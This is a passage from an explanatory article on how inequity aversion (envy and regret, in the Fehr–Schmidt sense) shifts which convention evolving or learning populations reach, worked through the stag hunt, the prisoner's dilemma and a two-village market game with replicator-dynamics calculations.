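# Inequity aversion and the choice of conventions in evolving and learning populations

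## What are conventions, envy and regret in these models?

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people in a group follow because the others do, although a different pattern would also have worked. Driving on the right and greeting people with a handshake instead of a bow are both conventions. Some possible conventions may benefit the group more than others, and some may be safer to follow when it is unclear what everybody else will do. Economists, philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have built models of how a population arrives at one convention rather than another.

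In the simplest of these models, individuals care only about their own payoffs. Inequity-averse individuals also dislike earning less than others (envy) or earning more than others (called regret here, though most authors call it guilt), and will give up some payoff to narrow the gap. These preferences could change which convention a population reaches. The population may evolve, with successful behaviour spreading from one individual to the next, or its members may each learn from their own experience.

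### The stag hunt

Conventions arise in coordination games, where each player does best by matching their actions to the others' and there is more than one way to do this. Each way is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner and don't mind at which of two restaurants. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, and the two equilibria are equally good.

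The two equilibria of the stag hunt, an example that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, are much less alike. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs are usually labelled with letters from the prisoner's dilemma. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) define them in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone, T the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and P the punishment for mutual defection. In the stag hunt, hunting stag counts as cooperating.

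| Payoff to the row player | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | R = 5 | S = 0 |
| Hunts hare | T = 3 | P = 1 |

These four numbers are made up for illustration. They satisfy R > T ≥ P > S, the ordering that *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives for the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is above R, so a player always does better by defecting against a cooperator. Here, a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 5 by also hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so all-stag is an equilibrium. A hunter whose partner hunts hare gets 1 by also hunting hare and 0 by hunting stag, so all-hare is an equilibrium too.

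Whether all-hare also counts as a convention depends on the definition. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account in 1969, and it is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Among other things, Lewis required that when all but one person conform, everyone prefer that the last person conform too. Hare hunting fails this condition in the table above, since a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and only 1 if the other also hunts hare. The philosopher Seumas Miller made much the same objection using a version of the game in which the hare hunter gets 1 either way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defined a convention more loosely as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction with more than one equilibrium, and all-hare meets that definition.

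In these models, "convention" has an even looser meaning. It is a stable pattern in a coordination game in which everyone plays the same equilibrium although another was available. This definition doesn't require players to have expectations, so it can apply to evolving populations, whose members may have none. The economist Robert Sugden similarly treats conventions as behaviour that, once established, can resist invasion by people who act differently.

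### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and maximin

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant when it gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. In the table, all-stag is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 5, while the other equilibrium gives each player 1.

Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced, concerns uncertainty about what the other player will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to an opponent who plays each action half the time. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, apply this test to the stag hunt. With the payoffs in the table, stag earns an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 against such an opponent and hare earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so all-stag is also risk-dominant.

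*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) states the criterion differently, following Harsanyi and Selten in comparing Nash products. The Nash product of an equilibrium is the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. It is (5 − 3)² = 4 for all-stag and (1 − 0)² = 1 for all-hare. The two tests always agree in a symmetric stag hunt, because R + S > T + P rearranges to R − T > P − S.

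The maximin action is the one with the best worst-case payoff. A stag hunter can get 0, while a hare hunter gets at least 1, so hare is the maximin action.

Maximin and risk dominance pick different equilibria in this table, though both sound like forms of caution. Maximin compares only the lowest payoff in each row, so hare would still be the maximin action if R were 5,000 instead of 5. Risk dominance depends on all four payoffs, and all-stag is risk-dominant here because a player gains 2 by joining a stag hunter but only 1 by joining a hare hunter. The difference is fairly small. If T were 4, the 50–50 test would give a tie, and if T were between 4 and 5, all-hare would be risk-dominant, in agreement with maximin.

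The literature on learning agents often confuses risk dominance with maximin. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) labels all-hare risk-dominant because the worst payoff from hare is better than the worst from stag, which is a maximin argument. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also labels hare risk-dominant, in a game with R = 4, S = 0 and T = P = 2. Both actions in that game earn 2 on average against an opponent who plays each action half the time, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. It is probably worth checking the payoffs before relying on the term in this literature.

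From here on, the safe convention is the one whose action loses a player the least if the others do not follow it. In the stag hunt, the safe convention is for everyone to hunt hare. It is safe in the maximin sense, even with payoffs like those in this table, where stag is risk-dominant.

The table also favors stag more than most laboratory games do. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 18 treatments in total, and hare was risk-dominant in 14 of the treatments and stag in only two. They also describe an extreme case in which two stag hunters get 1 each and two hare hunters get 0 each, but when a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets −100 and the hare hunter gets −1. All-stag is still payoff-dominant, but a player would have to be more than 98% sure that the other will hunt stag (100/102, by direct calculation) for stag to be the better choice.

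### Envy and regret as weights on payoff gaps

The standard way of writing inequity aversion into a game comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. They wanted a single explanation for why people in experiments share quite equally in two-person bargaining and yet produce very unequal outcomes in competitive markets. Write m₁ for a player's own material payoff and m₂ for the other player's. The player's utility is then

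U₁ = m₁ − α · max(m₂ − m₁, 0) − β · max(m₁ − m₂, 0)

The expression max(m₂ − m₁, 0) equals the gap when the other player is ahead and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The weight α is envy and β is regret. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) use the everyday names "envy" and "guilt" for the two aversions in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

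Applying the formula to each cell of the stag hunt gives a new game. Two stag hunters get 5 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. There is no gap within either pair, so utilities stay at 5 and 1. When one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. The stag hunter is behind by 3 and has utility 0 − 3α. The hare hunter is ahead by 3 and has utility 3 − 3β. In symbols, S becomes S − α(T − S) and T becomes T − β(T − S), while R and P do not change.

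| Utility of the row player | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 5 | −3α |
| Hunts hare | 3 − 3β | 1 |

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the mismatched stag hunter has utility −3 and the mismatched hare hunter 1.5. When a player is unsure what the other will do, the utility in each cell has to be calculated before averaging. If both hunters pick stag half the time, their average payoffs are equal, so averaging the payoffs first would show no inequity, even though half of their hunts end with 3 for one and 0 for the other.

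Fehr and Schmidt restrict the two weights, and some of the later models depend on how large α and β can be. They assume that β is no larger than α because they think people mind being behind more than being ahead, much as people mind losses more than gains in other settings. They cite an earlier study in which subjects ranked pairs of incomes and showed this pattern. Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence on this point as mixed.

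Fehr and Schmidt also keep β below 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because giving it away costs 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. At β = 1, the same player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. Capraro and colleagues reach the same limit by rewriting the utility of someone who is ahead of everyone as (1 − β) times own income plus β times the average income of the others, so own income has zero weight at β = 1.

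The lower bound β ≥ 0 rules out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt think such people exist but leave them out because these people would have almost no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the experiments they study. That may not be true in a stag hunt.

The envy parameter α has no upper limit. A player who is behind would pay a dollar to cut the other's payoff by (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 1.25 dollars at α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt say that behaviour in bargaining and public good games suggests that at least some people have an α that high. The textbook chapter *Homo reciprocans, Homo egualis, and Other Contributors to the Human Behavioral Repertoire* calls the type of person this model describes *Homo egualis*, who has a weak urge to reduce inequality when on top and a strong one when at the bottom.

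For N players the formula adds up the gaps with each of the others and divides by N − 1:

Uᵢ = mᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) · Σ max(mⱼ − mᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) · Σ max(mᵢ − mⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over every player j other than i, and α and β may differ from player to player. The division keeps the weight of inequity the same however large the group is. If three players earn 5, 3 and 0, the player earning 3 is 2 behind one player and 3 ahead of the other, and so has utility 3 − α − 1.5β. Fehr and Schmidt call the aversion self-centred because this player does not care about the gap of 5 between the other two.

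The formula does not specify whom people compare themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt treat this as an empirical question and assume, for laboratory games, that people compare themselves with the other players in their game. In a large population whose members meet in pairs, this means that each person compares themselves only with their partner. The assumption matters because two hare hunters who look only at each other see perfect equality, even if everyone around them is sharing stags.

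Some evidence also casts doubt on this utility function. Capraro and colleagues report experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which inequity aversion was consistent with 75% of the data and narrow self-interest with 68%. Preferences that put positive weight on both players' payoffs, whoever was ahead, were consistent with 97%. In these experiments one person chose how to divide money, which is quite different from playing a coordination game, but the results are a reason to treat α and β as only a convenient model of how people feel about payoff gaps.

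### Other things called regret

"Regret" has at least two other meanings in work on games and learning, and neither involves a comparison with other people.

Forgone-payoff regret is the difference between what a player got and what the best other action would have given against the same move by the other player. If one hunter goes for hare while the partner goes for stag, the hare hunter ends up 3 ahead and so loses 3β to regret in the Fehr–Schmidt sense. The hare hunter also has a forgone-payoff regret of 2, having got 3 when stag would have given 5. The partner, who got 0 and could have had 1, has a forgone-payoff regret of 1 and feels envy, but has no Fehr–Schmidt regret. When both hunters choose the same action, envy and both kinds of regret are zero. Capraro and colleagues describe minimax regret, a decision rule based on forgone payoffs in which a person chooses the action whose largest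 possible regret is smallest.

A learning rule is called no-regret if, in the long run, the learner's average payoff is at least as high as the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others. Suppose a player hunts hare for ten rounds while the partner hunts stag in six of them and hare in four. The player earns 6 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 22. Hunting stag every time would have earned 30, so the average regret is 0.8 per round. Under a no-regret rule, that figure would fall to zero or below as the rounds go on. The word "regret" also appears in the names of particular models, such as Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young's "regret testing", which Rescorla (2024), in *Notes to Convention*, lists among the notable dynamic models of how one equilibrium prevails over others.

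The bare word "regret" from here on means β, the dislike of being ahead. The other two senses appear under their full names.

### Populations that evolve and agents that learn

The most common model of an evolving population is the replicator equation, in which an action's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Let x be the share of stag hunters in a large population whose members meet in random pairs. A stag hunter meets another stag hunter with probability x, and so earns 5x on average. A hare hunter earns 3x + 1(1 − x), or 1 + 2x. With f for these average payoffs and f̄ for the average over the whole population, the equation is

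dx/dt = x (f_stag − f̄) = x (1 − x)(f_stag − f_hare)

The second form follows because f̄ is the average of the two payoffs, weighted by x and 1 − x. With the payoffs in the table, it equals x(1 − x)(3x − 1). The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone takes the same action. The sign of the whole expression depends only on which action earns more.

Biologists read the equation as a model of reproduction, in which payoffs are numbers of offspring. For human populations, it is more natural to read it as imitation, in which people occasionally copy someone who is doing better. A modeller can include envy and regret by replacing the material payoffs with the utilities from the second table. This assumes that people copy whoever is more content, not whoever earns more, and that their α and β stay fixed while their behaviour changes, though neither assumption is obviously right.

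The convention a population reaches depends on its starting share of stag hunters. If half the population hunts stag, stag hunters average 2.5 and hare hunters 2, so the share of stag hunters rises until everyone hunts stag. If only a fifth do, stag hunters average 1 and hare hunters 1.4, and stag hunting dies out. The threshold between these outcomes, x*, is one third for these payoffs without envy or regret. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the population reaches that convention. Here, the basin of all-hare is the starting shares below one third, and the basin of all-stag is those above it.

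Dal Bó and colleagues also use the phrase "basin of attraction", but they define it through beliefs. Their basin of attraction of stag is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which a player would still choose stag. For this table it is two thirds, the same as the length of the stag basin under the replicator equation, because both calculations find the point at which the two actions earn the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a convention can be more or less arbitrary, depending on how likely it was to emerge and how likely it is to persist. On that view, all-stag would be less arbitrary than all-hare because its basin is larger.

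A reinforcement learning agent learns by its own trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards actions that have brought higher rewards. In the stag hunt of *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021), an agent's whole strategy is a single probability of hunting stag, which it adjusts in small steps in whichever direction raises its expected reward. Q-learning agents instead keep a running estimate of each action's value. The agents of Hughes and colleagues use a neural network to choose actions from what they observe of a changing environment, and they learn to maximise the sum of their future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. An independent learner learns only from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too.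 The designer adds envy and regret by subtracting the α and β penalties from an agent's payoff before the agent learns from it.

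## Does envy push a population towards the safe convention?

In the replicator model, envy makes the safe convention more likely because it lowers the utility of hunting stag alone. Regret has the opposite effect because it lowers the utility of hunting hare when one's partner hunts stag and gets nothing. The stag hunt results here and below are calculated from the replicator equation and the Fehr–Schmidt utilities, except where a published source is named.

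### The threshold with envy and regret

Let x again be the share of stag hunters. With envy and regret included, the average utilities of the two kinds of hunter are

f_stag = xR + (1 − x)[S − α(T − S)]

f_hare = x[T − β(T − S)] + (1 − x)P

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting terms gives

f_stag − f_hare = x[R − T + β(T − S)] − (1 − x)[P − S + α(T − S)]

The bracket after x is the gain from hunting stag instead of hare when the partner hunts stag. Call it G. The bracket after (1 − x) is the loss from hunting stag instead of hare when the partner hunts hare. Call it L. Stag hunting spreads when xG is larger than (1 − x)L, so the threshold is x* = L/(L + G). Written out in full, this is

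x* = [P − S + α(T − S)] / [P − S + α(T − S) + R − T + β(T − S)]

A selfish player who hunts stag alone loses P − S, the difference between a hare and nothing. An envious player also minds that the partner gets T − S more, which adds α(T − S) to the loss. A selfish player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag misses out on R − T. Regret adds β(T − S) to that loss, the discomfort of having a hare while the partner has nothing. Raising α therefore always raises x*, and raising β always lowers it.

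With the payoffs used so far (R = 5, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), L is 1 + 3α and G is 2 + 3β.

| Envy α | Regret β | L | G | Threshold x* | Basin of all-hare | Basin of all-stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.48 | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.59 | 59% | 41% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.8 | 0.21 | 21% | 79% |

A selfish population that starts with half its members hunting stag ends up with everyone hunting stag. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the same starting point gives stag hunters an average utility of 1 and hare hunters 1.625, so everyone ends up hunting hare. The last row violates Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is no larger than α, but it gives an idea of the effect of regret without envy.

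Both conventions are still equilibria in every row. In a stag hunt R is larger than T and P is larger than S, so G and L are positive for any non-negative α and β. Hofbauer notes in the lecture slides *Equilibrium Selection* that every strict equilibrium (one where a player who deviates alone does strictly worse) attracts nearby populations under every evolutionary or adaptive dynamic. Envy and regret therefore only move the boundary between the basins. Even at α = 4, which Fehr and Schmidt think some people have, and β = 0.25, the threshold x* is 0.83, so a population that starts with 90% stag hunters still converges on everyone hunting stag. Regret can't eliminate the all-hare convention either, because x* stays above one sixth for any β below 1.

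This result depends on two hunters who make the same choice earning the same amount. If a convention gives its followers unequal payoffs, strong enough envy can stop it from being an equilibrium. The result also assumes that no one enjoys being ahead. If β were below −2/3 in this game, G would be negative and a hunter would rather take a hare than share a stag, so a population of such hunters could not sustain all-stag. Negative values of β above −2/3 shrink the stag basin without removing it. For example, with α = 0 and β = −0.3, the threshold is 0.48, the same as in the second row of the table.

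### When does the risk-dominant convention change?

Stag is risk-dominant when x* is below one half, which is the same as G being larger than L. Substituting the two expressions and rearranging gives

α − β < (R + S − T − P)/(T − S)

Only the difference between envy and regret matters here. For the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 1/3. The difference is 0.25 in the second row, so stag is still risk-dominant, and 0.75 in the third, so hare is risk-dominant.

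If β is no larger than α, the left-hand side can't be negative. When hare is risk-dominant among selfish players, the right-hand side is negative, so the condition fails and hare stays risk-dominant. When stag is risk-dominant among selfish players, the right-hand side is positive, but enough envy makes the condition fail. Fehr–Schmidt inequity aversion can therefore shift risk dominance from stag to hare, but never from hare to stag.

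Inequity aversion can either shrink or enlarge the stag basin. It shrinks the basin, by raising x* above its selfish value, only if α(R − T) is larger than β(P − S). In the running example, any positive α that is at least as large as β satisfies this. If T is 4.5 instead of 3, hare becomes risk-dominant and the selfish threshold is 0.67. With α = β = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.54, because equal amounts of envy and regret add the same number to L and G, which moves the threshold towards one half from either side. In this second game, the stag basin shrinks only if envy is more than twice as strong as regret. This may be the more relevant case for laboratory games, since hare was risk-dominant in most of the treatments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled.

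A change in risk dominance may matter more when people interact mainly with their neighbours. Hofbauer describes a model in which players are spread along a line, play with those nearby and move about at random. If everyone at one end starts out hunting stag and everyone at the other starts out hunting hare, the risk-dominant convention replaces the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, hare hunting would take over the line, whereas in a well-mixed population stag hunting would survive if more than 59% of people started out hunting stag. Risk dominance also affects which convention lasts when people make occasional mistakes.

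Envy favours the safe convention, but other kinds of concern for a partner's payoff can work against it. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) defines a prosocial agent's utility as (1 − w) times its own payoff plus w times its partner's. This is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with β = w and α = −w. Such an agent dislikes being ahead, as someone with regret does, but takes some pleasure in its partner's success when it is behind.

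In the running example, regret of 0.25 without envy lowers the threshold to 0.27, while a prosocial weight of 0.25 lowers it to 0.08. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the stag basin grows with either player's prosociality, and that mutual stag hunting is the only outcome left if just one player is prosocial enough. With these payoffs, that player's prosocial weight must be above one third. The player then prefers stag even when the partner hunts hare, because they give enough weight to the hare the partner catches, and the selfish partner does best to hunt stag too.

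### The prisoner's dilemma as a coordination problem

In the prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R, so selfish players have only one equilibrium, mutual defection. Regret can create another. A player who defects on a cooperator has utility T − β(T − S), while cooperating would give R. Mutual cooperation is therefore a strict equilibrium when

β > (T − R)/(T − S)

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because someone who cooperates alone gets S, which is less than P, and envy lowers their utility further. In terms of utilities, the players are now in a stag hunt. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, this requires β to exceed 0.4. The required value is always below 1, because R is larger than S, so some β that Fehr and Schmidt allow is always high enough.

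Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the same condition and a formula for the probability of cooperating that is identical to the one for x*. Hashidate uses the formula for a mixed-strategy equilibrium, where each player cooperates with the probability that leaves the other indifferent. He finds that this probability falls as R rises, which seems to suggest that larger rewards discourage cooperation. In the replicator model, however, the formula gives the share of cooperators needed before cooperation spreads, so a lower value means a larger basin of attraction for cooperation.

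One case in Hashidate's result looks mistaken. He states that players cooperate with certainty when β is below the required value, provided that α + β is large enough. But defecting always gives higher utility than cooperating against a defector, and when β is below that value it also does against a cooperator, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

The condition on α − β also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, where R − T and S − P are both negative, so (R + S − T − P)/(T − S) is negative. Defection is therefore risk-dominant whenever β is no larger than α. With the payoffs above and α = β = 0.6, regret makes universal cooperation possible, but because of envy, cooperation spreads only if more than 80% of the population already cooperates.

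Raising S, the payoff from cooperating alone, can even shrink this basin. If S rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold rises slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82. The higher S narrows the gap between a defector and the cooperator they exploit, which weakens the regret that sustains cooperation. Hashidate finds that the threshold rises with S whenever β is below (T − R)(1 + α)/(T − P), which is 0.8 in this example. This can't happen in a stag hunt, where T is smaller than R and a higher S always lowers the threshold.

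So far everyone has had the same α and β, but Hashidate also considers players who differ and who know only their own preferences. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q gives β a weight of q and α a weight of 1 − q, because regret matters only if the other cooperates and envy only if the other defects. At q = 1/2 the weights are equal, which is why risk dominance depends on α − β alone.

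He gives an example with R = 1, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 2, where α is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β between 0 and 3. There are equilibria where nobody cooperates and where about 86% cooperate, and an unstable one at about 39%, which corresponds to x*. However, both he and Fehr and Schmidt limit β to 1. If β is spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the same calculation gives universal defection as the only equilibrium. A population with varied preferences may therefore fail to support a cooperative convention even when many of its members have enough regret to support one among themselves.

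### Two populations and a curved boundary

With a single population, the boundary between the basins is a single number. Now suppose the players come from two populations, such as two villages whose hunters always pair up with someone from the other village. Let x be the share of stag hunters in one village and y the share in the other. The same equations describe two individuals who meet repeatedly and gradually adjust their probabilities of hunting stag.

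dx/dt = (L + G) x(1 − x)(y − x*)

dy/dt = (L + G) y(1 − y)(x − x*)

Each village responds to what the other does. If both shares are above x*, both rise until everyone hunts stag. If both are below, both fall. If x is below x* and y is above it, x rises while y falls, and the outcome depends on which crosses x* first.

The boundary can be found exactly. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) has a short derivation for a game with a threshold of 2/3, and the same steps work for any threshold. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves x on one side and y on the other:

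(x − x*)/(x(1 − x)) dx = (y − x*)/(y(1 − y)) dy

Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays constant as the two villages change:

x* ln x + (1 − x*) ln(1 − x) − x* ln y − (1 − x*) ln(1 − y)

The boundary consists of the starting points from which the villages approach the point where both shares equal x*. The quantity is zero at that point, so it is zero along the whole boundary. It is also zero whenever x = y, but two villages with equal shares move away from the point together. The boundary is therefore the other curve on which the quantity is zero, which slopes down from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

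For selfish hunters, with x* = 1/3, the curve satisfies x(1 − x)² = y(1 − y)², which solves to

y = 1 − [x + √(4x − 3x²)]/2

Both villages can end up at all-stag even if few people in one of them hunt stag at first, provided enough people in the other do. If only 10% of one village hunts stag, just under 65% of the other has to.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated the areas of the two basins in a stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, where hare is risk-dominant and the threshold is 2/3. If all starting points are equally likely, the villages end up at all-hare with probability 0.7364 and at all-stag with probability 0.2636. Swapping the roles of stag and hare gives the areas for a threshold of 1/3, so the selfish hunters in the running example reach all-stag from about 74% of starting points. The other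 figures in the last column below come from integrating the boundary numerically.

| Envy α | Regret β | All-stag basin, one population | All-stag basin, two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 52% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 41% | 37% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 79% | 88% |

The risk-dominant convention has a somewhat larger basin with two populations than with one, so envy shrinks the stag basin more with two. Going from selfish hunters to hunters with α = 1 and β = 0.25 shrinks it by 37 percentage points with two populations and by 26 with one.

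Exact basins of this kind are mostly limited to games with two actions. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, constructed a test based on payoffs. If a starting point passes, it is guaranteed to lead to a given equilibrium. As in the villages example, one population's lead can make up for the other's deficit. In two-action coordination games, the points that pass are exactly the basin, but in games with more actions, many points in the basin fail. With random payoffs and three actions, the simplest version of the test covered 47.5% of starting points, while 83.2% led to the chosen equilibrium. With six actions, the figures were 0.1% and 56.9%. Adding one more kind of prey to the hunt would make the effect of envy on the basins much harder to calculate.

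The two villages may also differ in their preferences. Suppose one has α = 1 and β = 0.25 and the other is selfish. To test for risk dominance in this case, Hofbauer compares the product of the two villages' values of G with the product of their values of L. The products are 2.75 × 2 = 5.5 for G and 4 × 1 = 4 for L, so stag is risk-dominant, although hare would be if both villages were envious. If half of each village hunts stag at the start, the conserved quantity for this game shows that both end up at all-stag.

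According to *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2015), an equilibrium has the larger basin if it is risk-dominant and is also reached from this half-and-half start. All-stag therefore has the larger basin when only one village is envious.

This doesn't hold for much stronger envy. If α in the envious village is 1.4, stag is still risk-dominant, by 5.5 to 5.2, but the half-and-half start now leads to all-hare. Envy increases the payoff differences in that village, and under the replicator equation larger differences mean faster change, so its members switch to hare before the selfish village can draw them towards stag. The model assumes that envious people change their behaviour faster, but whether they do is an open question.

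### A different updating rule

The results above also depend on how people respond to average payoffs. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) compares the usual equation with a log-linear one in a stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 3. Under the usual equation, the threshold y solves 2y = 3(1 − y), which gives 0.60. The log-linear version replaces the probabilities with their logarithms, so the threshold solves 2 ln y = 3 ln(1 − y), which gives about 0.43. Hare is risk-dominant in both cases, since risk dominance depends only on the payoffs.

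If the log-linear rule extends to inequity-averse players in the obvious way, the threshold solves G ln y = L ln(1 − y). In the running example, the threshold is then 0.62 for selfish hunters and 0.44 for hunters with α = 1 and β = 0.25, so envy would make the safe convention less likely. The rule is unusual, and the ordinary replicator equation is probably a better model of imitation, but the direction of envy's effect depends on which of the two is used.

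## What happens when the convention itself pays people unequally?

In the stag hunt, envy and regret matter only when people choose different actions. But many conventions leave some people better off than others even when everyone follows them, such as a custom that women do most of the housework. Envy then makes the convention less attractive, and if envy is strong enough, there may be no convention left. The village examples below are calculated from the Fehr–Schmidt utilities and the replicator equation.

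### How much envy can an unequal convention withstand?

Suppose that traders from a northern and a southern village meet in pairs, one from each village. Each trader has to decide in advance whether to go to the northern market or the southern one. If they go to different markets, both earn nothing. If they meet, the host earns H and the visitor, who has carried goods all the way there, earns L, which is smaller but still above zero. Always trading in the north is one convention and always trading in the south is the other. With H = 4 and L = 1, the payoffs (northerner first) are

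| | Southerner goes north | Southerner goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Northerner goes north | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Northerner goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

The host is ahead by H − L and has utility H − β(H − L). The visitor is behind by the same amount and has utility L − α(H − L). Two traders who miss each other both have 0, with no gap between them. The visitor would therefore rather miss the other trader than meet them when

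α > L/(H − L)

The limit is 1/3 in this example. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a host has utility 3.25 and a visitor −0.5. A northerner then does better in the north whatever the southerner does, getting 3.25 instead of 0 if the southerner comes north, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the southerner stays south. The same reasoning keeps the southerner in the south, so everyone stays at home and earns nothing, although either convention would have paid every trader at least 1. Holding the market in each village in turn would give everyone an average utility of 1.375, but the replicator equation can't represent taking turns.

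The limit on α depends only on the ratio of H to L. Regret doesn't affect it, because a host's utility is positive for any β below 1. If hosts earn twice as much as visitors, the limit is 1. Someone with an α of 4 would refuse to visit if hosts earned over 25% more than visitors.

A few people like this don't destroy a convention. If 10% of southerners refuse to travel and everyone else is below the limit, the villages can still trade in the north, and only 10% of meetings fail.

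The villages also coordinate if only one village's α is above the limit. Suppose southerners have α = 0.5 and northerners are selfish. Southerners never travel, and northerners would rather earn 1 in the south than 0 at home, so the southern market is the only equilibrium. The southerners get the convention they prefer because they are envious. Both villages earn nothing only when both are too envious to travel.

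### Holding out for the better side

If L is 2, the limit rises to 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, both conventions are still equilibria, but the value of being a visitor falls by half, while the value of being a host falls by only an eighth.

| | Selfish traders | α = 0.5, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a host | 4 | 3.5 |
| Utility of a visitor | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the other village that must stay at home before travelling pays | 67% | 78% |

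The last row follows from comparing the two actions. Suppose a share s of southerners stay at home. If everyone is selfish, a northerner averages 2s from going south and 4(1 − s) from staying in the north, and these are equal at s = 2/3. With envy and regret, the averages become s and 3.5(1 − s), which are equal at s = 7/9. The same is true for southerners, so with envy and regret, a larger share of the other village must stay at home before people in either village do better by leaving their own market.

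Regret alone would instead lower the figure to 64%, because it makes hosting less attractive. But envy has the larger effect whenever α/β is greater than L/H, which is always true when α is positive and β is no larger than α.

If the villages have the same preferences and envy is below the limit, inequity aversion doesn't move the boundary between the two basins. Let x be the share of northerners who go north and y the share of southerners who do. The boundary is the line x + y = 1 for any α and β. The two villages are mirror images, so neither convention can have the larger basin. Inequity aversion does move the balance point on this line, where both villages are indifferent between the markets. It shifts from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.78, 0.22), closer to the corner where everyone stays at home. At the new balance point, 65% of meetings fail, compared with 56% among selfish traders.

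Inequity aversion also slows the path to a convention. When nearly everyone stays at home, the few who travel get a visitor's utility while the rest get almost nothing. Travelling spreads at a rate of 2 among selfish traders and at a rate of 1 when α = 0.5, and the rate approaches zero as α approaches the limit.

The boundary does move if the villages differ. Suppose northerners are selfish and southerners have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If half of each village goes to each market at the start, the villages end up trading in the south. About 56% of starting points lead to the southern market, calculated by integrating the boundary numerically as for the two hunting villages earlier. A moderately envious village is therefore somewhat more likely to get the market it prefers.

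The published study closest to these calculations is by Ishii and Nishino, summarised in オペレーションズ・リサーチ's *論文誌掲載論文概要* (2021), a list of new papers in a Japanese operations research journal. They analysed coordination games with the replicator equation, defining fitness as utility that includes envy and regret, and solved some cases numerically. They found that the outcome changes once envy is large enough, that both envy and regret affect the path, and that inequity aversion can prevent coordination. They conclude that looking at a game's equilibria is not enough. In the villages with L = 2, for example, envy leaves the two conventions unchanged, but the villages take longer to reach one.

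### Adding an equal but poorer convention

Suppose the villages could also trade at a crossroads halfway between them, where both traders earn E. With H = 4, L = 1 and E = 0.5, selfish traders have three conventions to choose from, and both traders earn the least at the crossroads.

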